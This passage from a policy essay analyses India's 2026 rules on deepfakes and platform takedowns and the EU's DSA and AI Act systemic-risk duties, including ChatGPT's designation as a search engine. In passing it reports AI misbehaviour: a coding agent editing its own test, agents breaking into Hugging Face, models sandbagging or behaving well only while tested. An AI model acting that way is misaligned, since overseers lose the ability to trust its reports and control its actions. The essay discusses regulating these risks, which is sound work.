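- sexual material, including child abuse images and intimate images that the person shown did not agree to;
- false documents and electronic records;
- material about preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
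- deceptive depictions of real people or events.

The weapons category covers only SGI, even though it sounds like the dangerous capabilities that AI safety institutes test for. It applies to a realistic video of a man assembling a bomb, but not to a chatbot's written instructions for building one.

All other SGI must carry a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. Where technically feasible, it must also carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier, so that an investigator can trace it to the service that made it. The intermediary may not help users remove the label, notice or metadata. According to the ministry's FAQ, reproduced in MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, this rules out a "remove watermark" button or an option to export a file without its metadata.

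Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders, before publishing their material, whether it is synthetically generated information (SGI), check the answer with technical tools and label any SGI. A platform that knowingly allows, promotes or ignores rule-breaking SGI has failed in its due diligence.

The amendment also shortens nearly every deadline. A platform now has three hours instead of 36 to obey a court order or an official notice, and two hours instead of 24 to act on a complaint about nudity, sexual acts, impersonation or doctored images of a person. It must answer certain other removal requests within 36 hours instead of 72, and ordinary complaints within seven days instead of 15. It must also remind users of the rules every three months instead of once a year.

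Section 79 gives immunity to intermediaries that stay passive, so a platform that scans uploads and deletes some of them might worry about losing that immunity. Under the amendment, removing material in compliance with the rules, including with automated tools, does not break Section 79's conditions. This clause addresses the moderator's dilemma, much as Article 7 of the EU's Digital Services Act does. But Article 7 protects companies that voluntarily look for illegal content, while the Indian rules make much of that searching compulsory.

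### Who has an immunity to lose

The main penalty for breaking these rules is the loss of safe harbour, after which a victim or prosecutor can use other laws to pursue the platform over a user's video.

That threat works only on a company that has immunity. A social network usually does, but the maker of a video generator may not, for the same reason that a chatbot's developer may not. In July 2026, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and whether the government would issue guidelines to separate systems that find other people's content from systems that generate their own. Prasada announced no such guidelines. He replied that a service's status depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

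Developers' duties depend on whether the law treats them as intermediaries or authors. If a video generator counts as an intermediary, its maker must block, label and embed metadata, and may keep some immunity in return. If its maker is legally the author, the February rules arguably do not bind it, since they are addressed to intermediaries, but it may have to answer in court for what the generator produces. The ministry evidently expects the makers of such tools to comply, because it wrote duties for them, but it has not explained how a company that creates content can also qualify as an intermediary.

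### One cloned voice, from the app to the takedown

Suppose a fraudster wants a video in which a well-known banker recommends a fake investment scheme. The ministry's published answers list voice cloning as an example of SGI. If the app that makes the video counts as an intermediary, the rules apply like this:

| Stage | Who must act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster opens a voice-cloning app | The app | Warn users that unlawful SGI can bring punishment, account suspension and disclosure of their identity to victims | At least every three months |
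| The fraudster asks for the banker's voice | The app | Use reasonable technical measures to refuse, since the video would deceive people about what a real person said | Before it makes the video |
| The fraudster uploads the video | A large social network | Ask whether it is synthetic, check the answer, and label or block it | Before publication |
| The banker complains of impersonation at 11:00 | The network | Remove the video or block access | 13:00 |
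| An authorised official sends a notice at 11:00 instead | The network | Remove the video or block access | 14:00 |
| The network has removed the video | The network | Take appropriate action against the account, such as suspension, without spoiling the evidence | Expeditiously |

The later steps are more dependable. A fraudster will answer "no" to the question about synthetic material, so the check before publication depends entirely on the network's detector. If the detector misses the clone, the network has not necessarily broken the rules, which require "reasonable and proportionate" measures. The first two steps do not apply if the fraudster runs a free voice-cloning model on a home computer, because no company controls the fraudster's use of the model.

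Labelling also leaves a gap, because the duty applies to SGI that the rules permit, and the banker's video is a kind that the app should never have produced. An app that fails to detect the fraud may still label the video as routine output. But if the video comes from a tool that doesn't comply with the rules, it will carry no label, and viewers who have learned to look for labels may trust it more because it has none.

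The rules would work much better if the same bank made an advertisement with a clone of its own chief executive's voice, with consent and a truthful script. The app would add a label and an identifier, the bank would declare the video as synthetic, and the network would show the label. Honest users would have a clear procedure, and the public would know that the voice is synthetic. Protection against the fraudster depends on how quickly somebody notices the video and complains.

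### What the ministry changed after consulting

The ministry's October 2025 draft defined SGI as almost anything "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered", according to ThePrint, an Indian news site, but the final version concentrates on material that misrepresents people or events. The ministry also dropped a requirement that labels on images cover 10 per cent of the visible area. Labels must instead be prominent, according to *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026).

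Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft text in Courtbook's *India's New IT Rules 2025* (2025) would have required a label or permanent metadata, and the final rules require both where feasible. The draft applied the labelling duty to tools for creating or altering SGI, and the final rules extend it to services for publishing, transmitting and sharing it. The three-hour deadline was not in the draft, according to TelecomLive's *Social media firms must remove 'unlawful, hurtful' content within three hours*. Companies and campaigners therefore could not comment on it in that consultation.

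In *Proposed Rules for AI Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*, the law firm Nishith Desai Associates had worried that the draft's definition of SGI could cover text corrected with AI. The ministry fixed that by limiting SGI to sound and images. The firm also thought that obvious parody might escape the definition but that satire and re-enactments would be harder to classify, leaving platforms to decide. The rules still contain no express exception for satire, and a comedian's realistic impression of a minister can deceive a viewer who sees ten seconds of it without the title.

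The short deadlines make such judgements worse. Singh reports fears that platforms will rely on automated systems and delete parody or political commentary, because staff can't review a disputed video properly in a few hours. Smaller companies will also struggle to pay for detection and metadata systems. Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a video had gone viral. They are right that the harm happens quickly, but that justifies some fast removals better than others. A woman's report of a fake nude image of herself is a clear case, and a two-hour deadline spares her a day of humiliation. A court may take months to decide whether a mocking video of a politician is unlawful, but a platform with three hours to act and its immunity at stake will usually delete the video before that question is settled.

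### Orders, advisories and the price of immunity

The threat that the three-hour deadline poses to lawful speech depends on who can issue the notices. Indian law gives the government two routes, which Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes. Section 69A allows blocking orders on specified grounds. The removal clause of Section 79 covers unlawful content more generally, and officials use it through the Sahyog portal, run under the Home Ministry.

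In its failed challenge to that portal, X Corp also argued that the *Shreya Singhal* judgment protected platforms from such notices. Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court answered that *Shreya Singhal* concerned the older 2011 rules and could not simply be applied to those of 2021. The case was not about AI, but it matters for the AI rules that followed because the notices the court upheld now trigger the three-hour takedown deadline. An assessment quoted in Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) describes the newer procedure as simpler and faster, but without hearings, review by an independent committee or public disclosure.

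The February amendment slightly tightens control over who can send notices, because the government must now authorise officers by written order first. Police officers who send them must still hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General, as they have since the safeguards of November 2025. But the amendment also allows each police administration to have more than one such officer, so more people may be able to demand removals.

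On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a larger change, under which platforms would lose their immunity if they did not obey its clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. Until then, platforms could dispute or delay acting on an advisory without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). If the proposed rule had been in force when the ministry issued its advisory of 1 March 2024, a platform that released an "untested" model without permission would have risked its immunity, even though the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

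The ministry presented the draft as "clarificatory and procedural", but the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy, says in *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that the changes are substantive and risk expanding censorship. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, called the power to issue binding instruments sweeping, as ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) reports. Their objection is persuasive because the ministry can issue an advisory overnight, without the consultation that normally precedes a rule. In August an official said the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

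The government has also used intermediary status to put pressure on platforms. In September it challenged Meta's status over advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026)), and it had already sent X a notice about sexual images made with the chatbot Grok. On 2 December it issued a more welcome advisory, which asked platforms to tell users about takedown notices that affect them (Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026)). A user who sees the notice at least knows whom to challenge. The draft rule would make that advisory binding too, so the ministry could also protect users with the power that critics fear.

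### Voluntary guidelines and a safety institute

The India AI Governance Guidelines, a non-binding document that the ministry published on 5 November 2025, list loss of control as one of six kinds of risk. The others are malicious use, bias, failures of transparency, systemic risk and threats to national security. The guidelines recommend human oversight as a safeguard.

They ask developers to obey existing law, publish transparency reports, give people a way to complain and adopt voluntary standards. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, which could include coding agent failures as well as deepfakes. One of their seven principles puts innovation ahead of restraint, other things being equal, and they see no need for a separate AI law at present. They say it is unclear how the old definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate content, a question Prasada left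 open in Parliament.

The AI Safety Institute has a similarly limited role. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced it in January 2025 as a network of universities and research bodies around a central hub. It does research and helps develop tests and standards suited to India, but it cannot force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. A developer that declines to test whether its agent deceives users therefore risks little under either arrangement, while a social network may lose its immunity if it leaves a deepfake online for four hours after an official notice.

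### What "safe" means to ministers, and the case for it

Indian officials used the language of safety for the internet before they used it for AI. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, a summary on a government information site, gives the aim of the 2021 rules as an "Open, Safe & Trusted Internet". The government's AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar, which includes the safety institute. The shared phrase is weak evidence of a shared idea, but the government also cited the pillar in a July 2026 statement about deepfakes, together with research projects that included Saakshya, AI Vishleshak and a real-time detector of cloned voices. In the same statement, it reported 6,650 cyber security workshops attended by more than 1.1 million people (IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains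 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026)).

Modi spoke in much the same way at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the week the new rules took effect. He proposed authenticity labels for digital content and compared them to nutrition labels on food. He also touched on control, saying people should give AI room to develop but keep command of it, as a driver does with a GPS that suggests a route. The comparison fits a system that offers advice and waits, but not an agent that acts first or misreports what it has done.

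When Indian ministers talk about safe AI, they mostly mean protecting people from deepfakes, fraud and abuse. Their statements in Parliament may overstate this focus, because ministers there answer members' questions, and members ask about deepfakes. The governance guidelines also show that officials know about a wider range of risks. The risks they attached penalties to are the clearest sign of their priorities.

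There is a good case for those priorities. ThePrint describes a rise in deepfake pornography made without consent, impersonation scams, and misleading clips during elections and periods of social tension. These harms already have victims, in a country where almost a billion people were eligible to vote in 2024, and a false video of a riot could help to provoke real violence. The government can also act on these harms because it has direct power over the platforms that spread the material, but much less over how a foreign company trains its models. A permission system like the one of March 2024 could also delay tools that Vikaspedia lists as benefits, such as local-language material, aids for people with disabilities and cheap design software for small businesses.

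This argument supports putting present harms first, but it doesn't justify leaving the other risks without a binding rule. A duty to report serious failures by AI agents would cost far less than scanning every upload on a large social network, and would not require officials to judge anyone's speech. Loss of control is harder to dismiss as a distant worry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If an Indian company's agent did the same, the February rules would not require anyone to report it, because the agent would have produced no deceptive picture, voice or video.

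## The European Union: systemic risk from platforms to models

Unlike India, the EU has binding rules for dangers that an AI system can create without publishing anything. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most advanced models to look for such dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act calls them "systemic risks", a term the Digital Services Act (DSA) had already used for the harms of very large platforms and search engines. Its reuse in the AI Act is a good test of whether officials can adapt a platform rule to concerns about an AI system's goals.

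### What the DSA requires of platforms

Article 34 of the DSA requires a very large service to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that come from its design, its functioning or the way people use it. The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025) goes through the four categories:

- the spread of illegal content, including offers of unlawful products;
- actual or foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
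- such effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- such effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 then requires the provider to reduce the risks it has found, for example by changing the service's design or its terms and conditions. Other articles let outsiders check the work. The provider must pay for a yearly audit, give researchers access to some of its data, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a fee for supervising it.

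Suppose a video platform finds that teenagers who watch one dieting video soon receive hundreds more. None of the videos is illegal, so a takedown rule like India's does not apply. The platform must still assess whether its recommendation system endangers minors' health under Article 34 of the DSA, and it might have to change the ranking under Article 35. The DSA is a more promising starting point for AI than safe harbour because this duty covers how a system behaves across millions of cases.

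The DSA does not define "systemic", and Amazon tried to use that omission after the Commission designated the Amazon Store as a very large platform in 2023. It argued that its store could not pose systemic risks because one marketplace's failure, unlike a bank's, does not bring down others. The General Court disagreed on 19 November 2025, holding that the DSA deals with risks to "society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. The court pointed out that Amazon's own advertising terms banned deceptive claims and political campaigning, which suggests that a shop can carry such material.

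The judges also upheld the user count as a criterion. The Commission had considered assessing each platform's social and economic effects, but decided that this would take longer, cost more and leave companies less certain of their position. Amazon failed to show that the legislature's choice was "manifestly inappropriate", which was the standard it had to meet.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, reads it as a break with financial law, so that only a risk's scale and impact count. He also finds hints that the four categories are a complete list. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the judges rejected only one use of the banking comparison. The DSA still works like bank supervision, since it puts heavier duties on the largest firms and acts before the harm happens. Stanescu also seems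 right that the judges did not decide whether the list is complete, because they only had to consider the risks that Amazon disputed. If it is complete, a platform would have no duty to assess an AI assistant that deceives its operators, unless the deception also harmed one of the listed interests.

The Commission won the case but has appealed, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge these provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

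### What the first risk reports showed

The largest platforms published their first risk assessments and audits in November 2024. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, cites an early analysis warning that the companies had concentrated on what users post, at the expense of risks from their own design and algorithms. So even under a law that covers design, companies went back to content moderation. This suited them because a platform can count the posts it removed, and because blaming users is more comfortable than admitting that a profitable recommendation system does harm. Some platforms also listed restrictions on lawful posts among their measures, which will not reassure anyone who suspects that "systemic risk" is a pretext for censorship.

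Researchers also disagreed about how to assess systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews a literature that has not even settled which system a company should assess: the whole platform, the recommendation algorithm or the advertising delivery system. It cites work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on what they call a convergence problem, in which computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers can each model a risk legitimately but get incompatible results. Neither regulators nor platforms have a principled way to choose between them. Two platforms could therefore study the same danger to teenagers and publish findings that nobody can compare.

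### The AI Act's version

The AI Act's strictest duties for models cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, if they pose systemic risk. Unlike the DSA, the Act defines the term. As Hacker and colleagues explain, Article 3(65) has three elements:

- The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
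- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. At a billion billion operations per second, reaching that threshold would take almost four months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

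Article 55 then imposes four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find faults; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | The design, functioning or use of a service | The capabilities of a model |
| **Trigger** | 45 million monthly EU users and designation by the Commission | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; or a Commission decision |
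| **How the harm spreads** | Among users | Through products built on the model |
| **Moment of the duty** | At least once a year | Throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release for developers who follow the Code of Practice |
| **Evidence** | Risk assessments, independent audits, data for researchers | Model evaluations, attack tests and incident reports; outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions |
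| **Supervisor** | The Commission | The Commission, through its AI Office |

The difference in timing probably matters most for alignment. A platform's risks develop as people use it, so a yearly check makes sense. A model that deceives its testers has that tendency before customers use it, and once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

Both laws apply when a platform builds a model into its service. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests presuming that such a company has met its duties for the model if it has managed its risks under the DSA, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model. This saves a company from doing the same work twice, but it could miss problems with the model's goals. If a social network's assistant secretly worked against its operators' instructions, the DSA assessment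 might not cover that, and the presumption would hold until somebody found out. Hacker and colleagues think the arrangement can work only if companies assess the platform and the model together. They add that the Commission's proposal for a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, gave the DSA a larger role by assigning advance investigations of these combined services to the Commission's DSA team.

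### Where the AI Act's definition came from

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), negotiators turned to general-purpose models only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and they added systemic risk at a late stage. The concept had long been used in finance and had recently entered the DSA. Carey does not say which source the negotiators drew on, but the wording offers some clues.

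The DSA refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on interests that include fundamental rights, public security and public health. The AI Act uses nearly the same phrase, "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", for the same three interests, and adds safety and society as a whole. Its recitals also refer to the DSA, and it assigns supervision to the same institution. By the test applied earlier to American bills, this is strong evidence that the AI Act borrowed from the DSA.

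The other elements seem to have come from elsewhere. The DSA does not require an effect on the EU market, whereas a 2010 regulation on financial stability defines systemic risk partly by "serious negative consequences for the internal market". The AI Act's market clause looks closer to that definition, although it could also reflect the Act's roots in product-safety law. The link to high-impact capabilities has no counterpart in either field and came from the debate about advanced AI. The drafters therefore combined the DSA's account of who might be harmed with a new account of where the risk originates. Carey calls the addition hasty, and haste would help explain why they reused familiar phrases.

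### How loss of control reached the list

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) does not mention loss of control. Recital 110 refers to problems of control and alignment, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and discrimination, but not in enough detail for a developer to build a testing programme. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that shows developers one way to comply, supplied that detail. Independent experts led the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

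The first draft, of November 2024, had six kinds of systemic risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*:

- cyber-attacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

In the third draft (March 2025), the experts moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* called the optional list "shockingly broad". The list also contained privacy, free expression, democratic processes, sexual images of children, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal, hateful or false content. Most of the harms the DSA covers were therefore on the optional list, while loss of control stayed on the compulsory one.

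The experts explained that these risks were "better addressed" by other laws, including the DSA. Because Europe already had a law about online content, the people drafting rules for AI felt able to leave most of that subject out and concentrate on what was new, including goal-level concerns.

CDT objected that the DSA would not fill the gap. The DSA's risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and even a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT is covered only if the Commission designates it as one. A model sold to employers for sorting job applications could discriminate on a large scale without being covered. The drafters had also read the AI Act as covering only risks from the most advanced capabilities. In response, CDT cited research showing that larger models were more prejudiced against African American English even though they processed it more accurately. Both objections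 are sound, and the final Code only partly addresses them.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) appeared in July 2025 and lists four risks that developers who sign it must assess: weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The items on the earlier optional list are now examples that a developer must consider when deciding whether its model poses any other systemic risk. Automated AI research, previously a separate item, is now among the model capabilities that could create a risk, and the description of loss of control covers models that create or improve AI systems by themselves.

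That description is about goals. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists causes of loss of control that include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the pursuit of power. The Code also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its list of tendencies includes lawlessness, collusion with other AI systems and a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways".

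The Code sets out how a developer should test for all this:

1. Draw up scenarios in which each risk might come about.
2. Evaluate the model with methods that reduce the chance of deception, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.
3. Give the evaluators enough access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks.
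4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards and assess the model again.

This process could have caught the coding agent that edits its own test. A single altered test at one company is far too small to be a systemic risk, but a developer assessing loss of control before release should want to know whether its model falsifies results when nobody is checking. The Code gives developers a reason to investigate this, and none of the platform laws does.

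Officials can therefore adapt a platform instrument for alignment, at least on paper. They kept the routine of assessing a risk, reducing it and showing the work to a supervisor, and they learned what to look for from AI safety researchers. Some of this knowledge has also reached the companies' own documents. A *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) for frontier models, hosted by the AI evaluation group METR, uses the Code's four named risks as its main categories.

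### Which law has the better concept?

Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA's approach. They mainly object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, when older and smaller ones can also do widespread harm. They mention image generators, well behind the frontier, that people use to make fake nude pictures. Oddly, a model can also stop counting as one of the most advanced because a competitor releases a better one, even though nothing about the first model or its users has changed.

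Studies generally find that newer and larger models invent fewer facts, so it is hard to call false answers a risk "specific" to the best models. But a polished false answer from a trusted model may mislead more people than a clumsy one. Hacker and colleagues find only a narrow basis for covering such errors under the AI Act. The DSA covers them if they threaten elections or personal rights and a very large platform or search engine has built the model into its service.

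They would instead define systemic risk by four features: the scale of the damage, harm to groups or institutions beyond the sum of individual injuries, how hard the damage is to reverse, and the connections through which one failure causes others. A separate rule could then determine which developers have to comply. That seems a clear improvement, because small companies' models can still be harmful even though a legislature may have good reasons to spare those companies paperwork.

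The DSA's concept of systemic risk is probably better suited to discrimination and false information, but the AI Act's focus on capability fits loss of control better, since a model needs considerable skill to evade oversight or copy itself to another computer. Reach, which the Amazon judges put at the centre of the DSA's concept, is a poor guide to that danger. An agent with a few hundred users, or none outside its developer's offices, could still break into a power company. The proposal from Hacker and colleagues would cover both kinds of danger, and it expressly includes coordinated failures among many AI agents.

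Carey doubts that either kind of definition can do what lawmakers want. He argues that the AI Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do, makes that ignorance permanent by writing it into a legal category, and then leaves developers to decide what the category contains. He also faults the Act for attaching duties to a model when much of the harm comes from a finished system built on it. A coding agent, for example, combines a model with the tools and permissions that let it edit files.

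The Code partly addresses this. It lists four risks that no signatory can exclude, and developers who follow it must take account of the software around a model where they can reasonably foresee it. But the Code is voluntary and, by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Carey is right that developers still have wide discretion over all other risks.

Both laws face a constitutional objection. The EU's courts have long held that only its legislature may make political choices, roughly those that weigh competing interests without objective criteria that a judge could check. Palumbo notes that some of the interests the DSA protects are broadly phrased and "politically-laden". The DSA leaves companies to decide what healthy civic discourse is and how much lawful speech to restrict for its sake. They are supervised by the Commission, which enforces the law and can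 also influence them through codes and informal talks. Defenders can reply that the legislature granted these powers itself and required proportionate measures, but people who disagree about the size of the danger are likely to disagree about which measures are proportionate.

This objection applies to AI too, though it seems weaker at first because the risks the Code names divide people less than civic discourse does. At the fourth step of the Code's process, each developer proposes its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but it is surely a political question how great a chance of losing control of a powerful model a society should accept.

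### Whether developers will repeat the platforms' mistakes

Developers have the same incentives that platforms had. They assess their own products, they know more about them than the supervisor does, and a bad result could delay a profitable release. In some respects the Code gives them less discretion. Platforms could choose to focus on users' posts, but a developer who signs must analyse loss of control before the model goes on sale. An evaluator can also run the same test on two models and compare the scores, whereas two platforms' reports on civic discourse were hard to compare.

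The outside checks are weaker than they look, though. Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well, but a developer can do without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified. The second draft had encouraged developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports, according to CDT, but the third asked for publication only where it was necessary to assess or reduce a risk. By contrast, the platforms' first reports were public, so outsiders could criticise them.

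A second exemption, which bears more directly on alignment, lets a developer forgo an outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Apart from minor differences, the new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general abilities and abilities relevant to the risk. For the model's tendencies, the Code requires only that there be no known differences likely to increase the risk materially. The developer must allow a margin for uncertainty, but a model that is no more capable than its predecessor and more inclined to deceive could still qualify if nobody had looked for the change.

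The AI Office could make up for some of this by checking the developers' work, if it had enough skilled staff. The experts who chaired the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team for the AI Act to 200. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI, and they asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. They had drafted the chapter for about five to fifteen companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. The office would then have less time to question each report it received.

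The platforms' reports focused on users' posts, and a developer's report could be weak in a similar way. The developer could fill it with scores for how well a model hacks or writes code, and write little about whether the model would hack without being asked. That is harder to measure, partly because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

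## ChatGPT and Grok under rules written for platforms

The Digital Services Act can also apply to AI products, but the Commission must first decide what kind of online service a chatbot is. EU legislators adopted the Act a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its categories don't mention chatbots. In 2026 the Commission had to deal with ChatGPT, a standalone service, and Grok, which also works inside X, a social network already subject to the Act's strictest duties.

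### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Until then the category had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The legal test is in Article 3(j), which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes in full. It has four parts:

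- The service is an intermediary service.
- Users can enter queries to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language.
- A query can be on any subject and take any form, such as a keyword or a voice request.
- The service returns results, in any format, in which users can find information related to the request.

When somebody asks ChatGPT which pharmacies in Ghent are open on Sunday, it may search the web, read a few pages and write a short answer with links. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that this meets the definition of a search engine, because the definition allows results in any format. Some websites block ChatGPT, but the words "in principle" in the definition allow for that, and even Google indexes only a fraction of the web. They also cite a recital of the AI Act under which a chatbot can provide a search engine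 if it searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer.

ChatGPT can also answer from its training, without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse would count this as search too, because it meets the same need and because a model finds facts in its parameters somewhat as a search engine finds pages in its index. This argument is less convincing, because Article 3(j) requires searches of websites and the recital they rely on describes a chatbot that performs such searches. A model answering from its training isn't searching websites, even if it was trained on their text.

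The first part of the test is also awkward because the DSA doesn't say whether a search engine is a mere conduit, a cache or a host. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is a host, because it stores what users type. They accept that ChatGPT's answers are not hosted content, so their case depends on the prompts and other material that users supply. Before the designation, Barata objected in Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT under the DSA* that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search. The European Commission has published very little reasoning. It says ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

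The user numbers were much easier to assess, because OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The count has since risen to about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Both figures exclude people who use ChatGPT without its search function.

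### What OpenAI must do, and from when

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the services four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet their new duties. News reports gave other dates. Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December. The Commission's date is the one to use, and the November date is a mistake because it falls only three months after the announcement.

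OpenAI's first assessment of systemic risks is due when its duties under the Act start, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. After that, it must meet the same requirements as other very large services for yearly assessments, audits and researchers' access to data. It must also set up a separate compliance function and publish a repository of the advertisements it shows. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

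A very large service must also assess its risks before it launches a new function that is likely to have a critical effect on them. This duty is harder to apply to AI. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out that generative AI changes quickly through model updates, and that companies have little guidance on how to make these assessments. OpenAI can replace the model behind ChatGPT without changing anything on the screen, and the new model might flatter users more than the old one did. If a new model doesn't count as a new function, OpenAI could wait until its next yearly assessment to examine the change, after many millions of people had used the model.

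### Why not a platform?

On the same day, the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users can spread third-party content to the public. A chatbot's answer doesn't fit that description well, because the user asked for it but didn't write it, and usually nobody else sees it.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material and would have brought safe harbour. The first point seems right, because calling ChatGPT a platform would have suggested that someone other than OpenAI supplies the answers.

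The second point is overstated. Running a platform doesn't give a company a host's protection for its own words, as Google had learned in Munich three months earlier. OpenAI's lawyers would surely have quoted the label in court, but it would not have settled a libel case. The search engine label doesn't settle one either, because the Act also treats search engines as intermediaries.

In February a Commission official said that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send users to a website, according to *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform' under DSA* (Stieffatre, 2026). The official added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is".

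One part of ChatGPT does look like a platform. Paying users can make "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with added instructions and documents, and publish them for any registered user to find. If someone publishes a custom GPT with instructions to recommend a fake cancer cure, it has an author and a stored text, and it can be taken down. Lorente and Gardhouse would therefore treat ChatGPT as partly a search engine and partly a platform. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many Europeans use custom GPTs, so it is hard to say whether they would pass the threshold for a platform.

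### Does the designation cover conversation?

The word "hybrid" leaves open how much of ChatGPT has to meet the new duties. On the narrow reading, which Stan gives drawing on reporting by Politico, the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. It may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for and ChatGPT's answer includes a false claim about one of them.

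The Commission's earlier decisions give this reading some support. It designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp for Channels, a broadcasting feature with 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the narrow reading and already counts its users that way.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, suggest that OpenAI could have to assess the risks of ChatGPT's chat function without the Commission designating it separately. The duty to assess risks in Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", and they argue that the chat function could be a related system of the search function. Even if this argument fails, they think Article 34 allows a broad look at the model, since its training and choice of sources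 affect every answer the search function gives.

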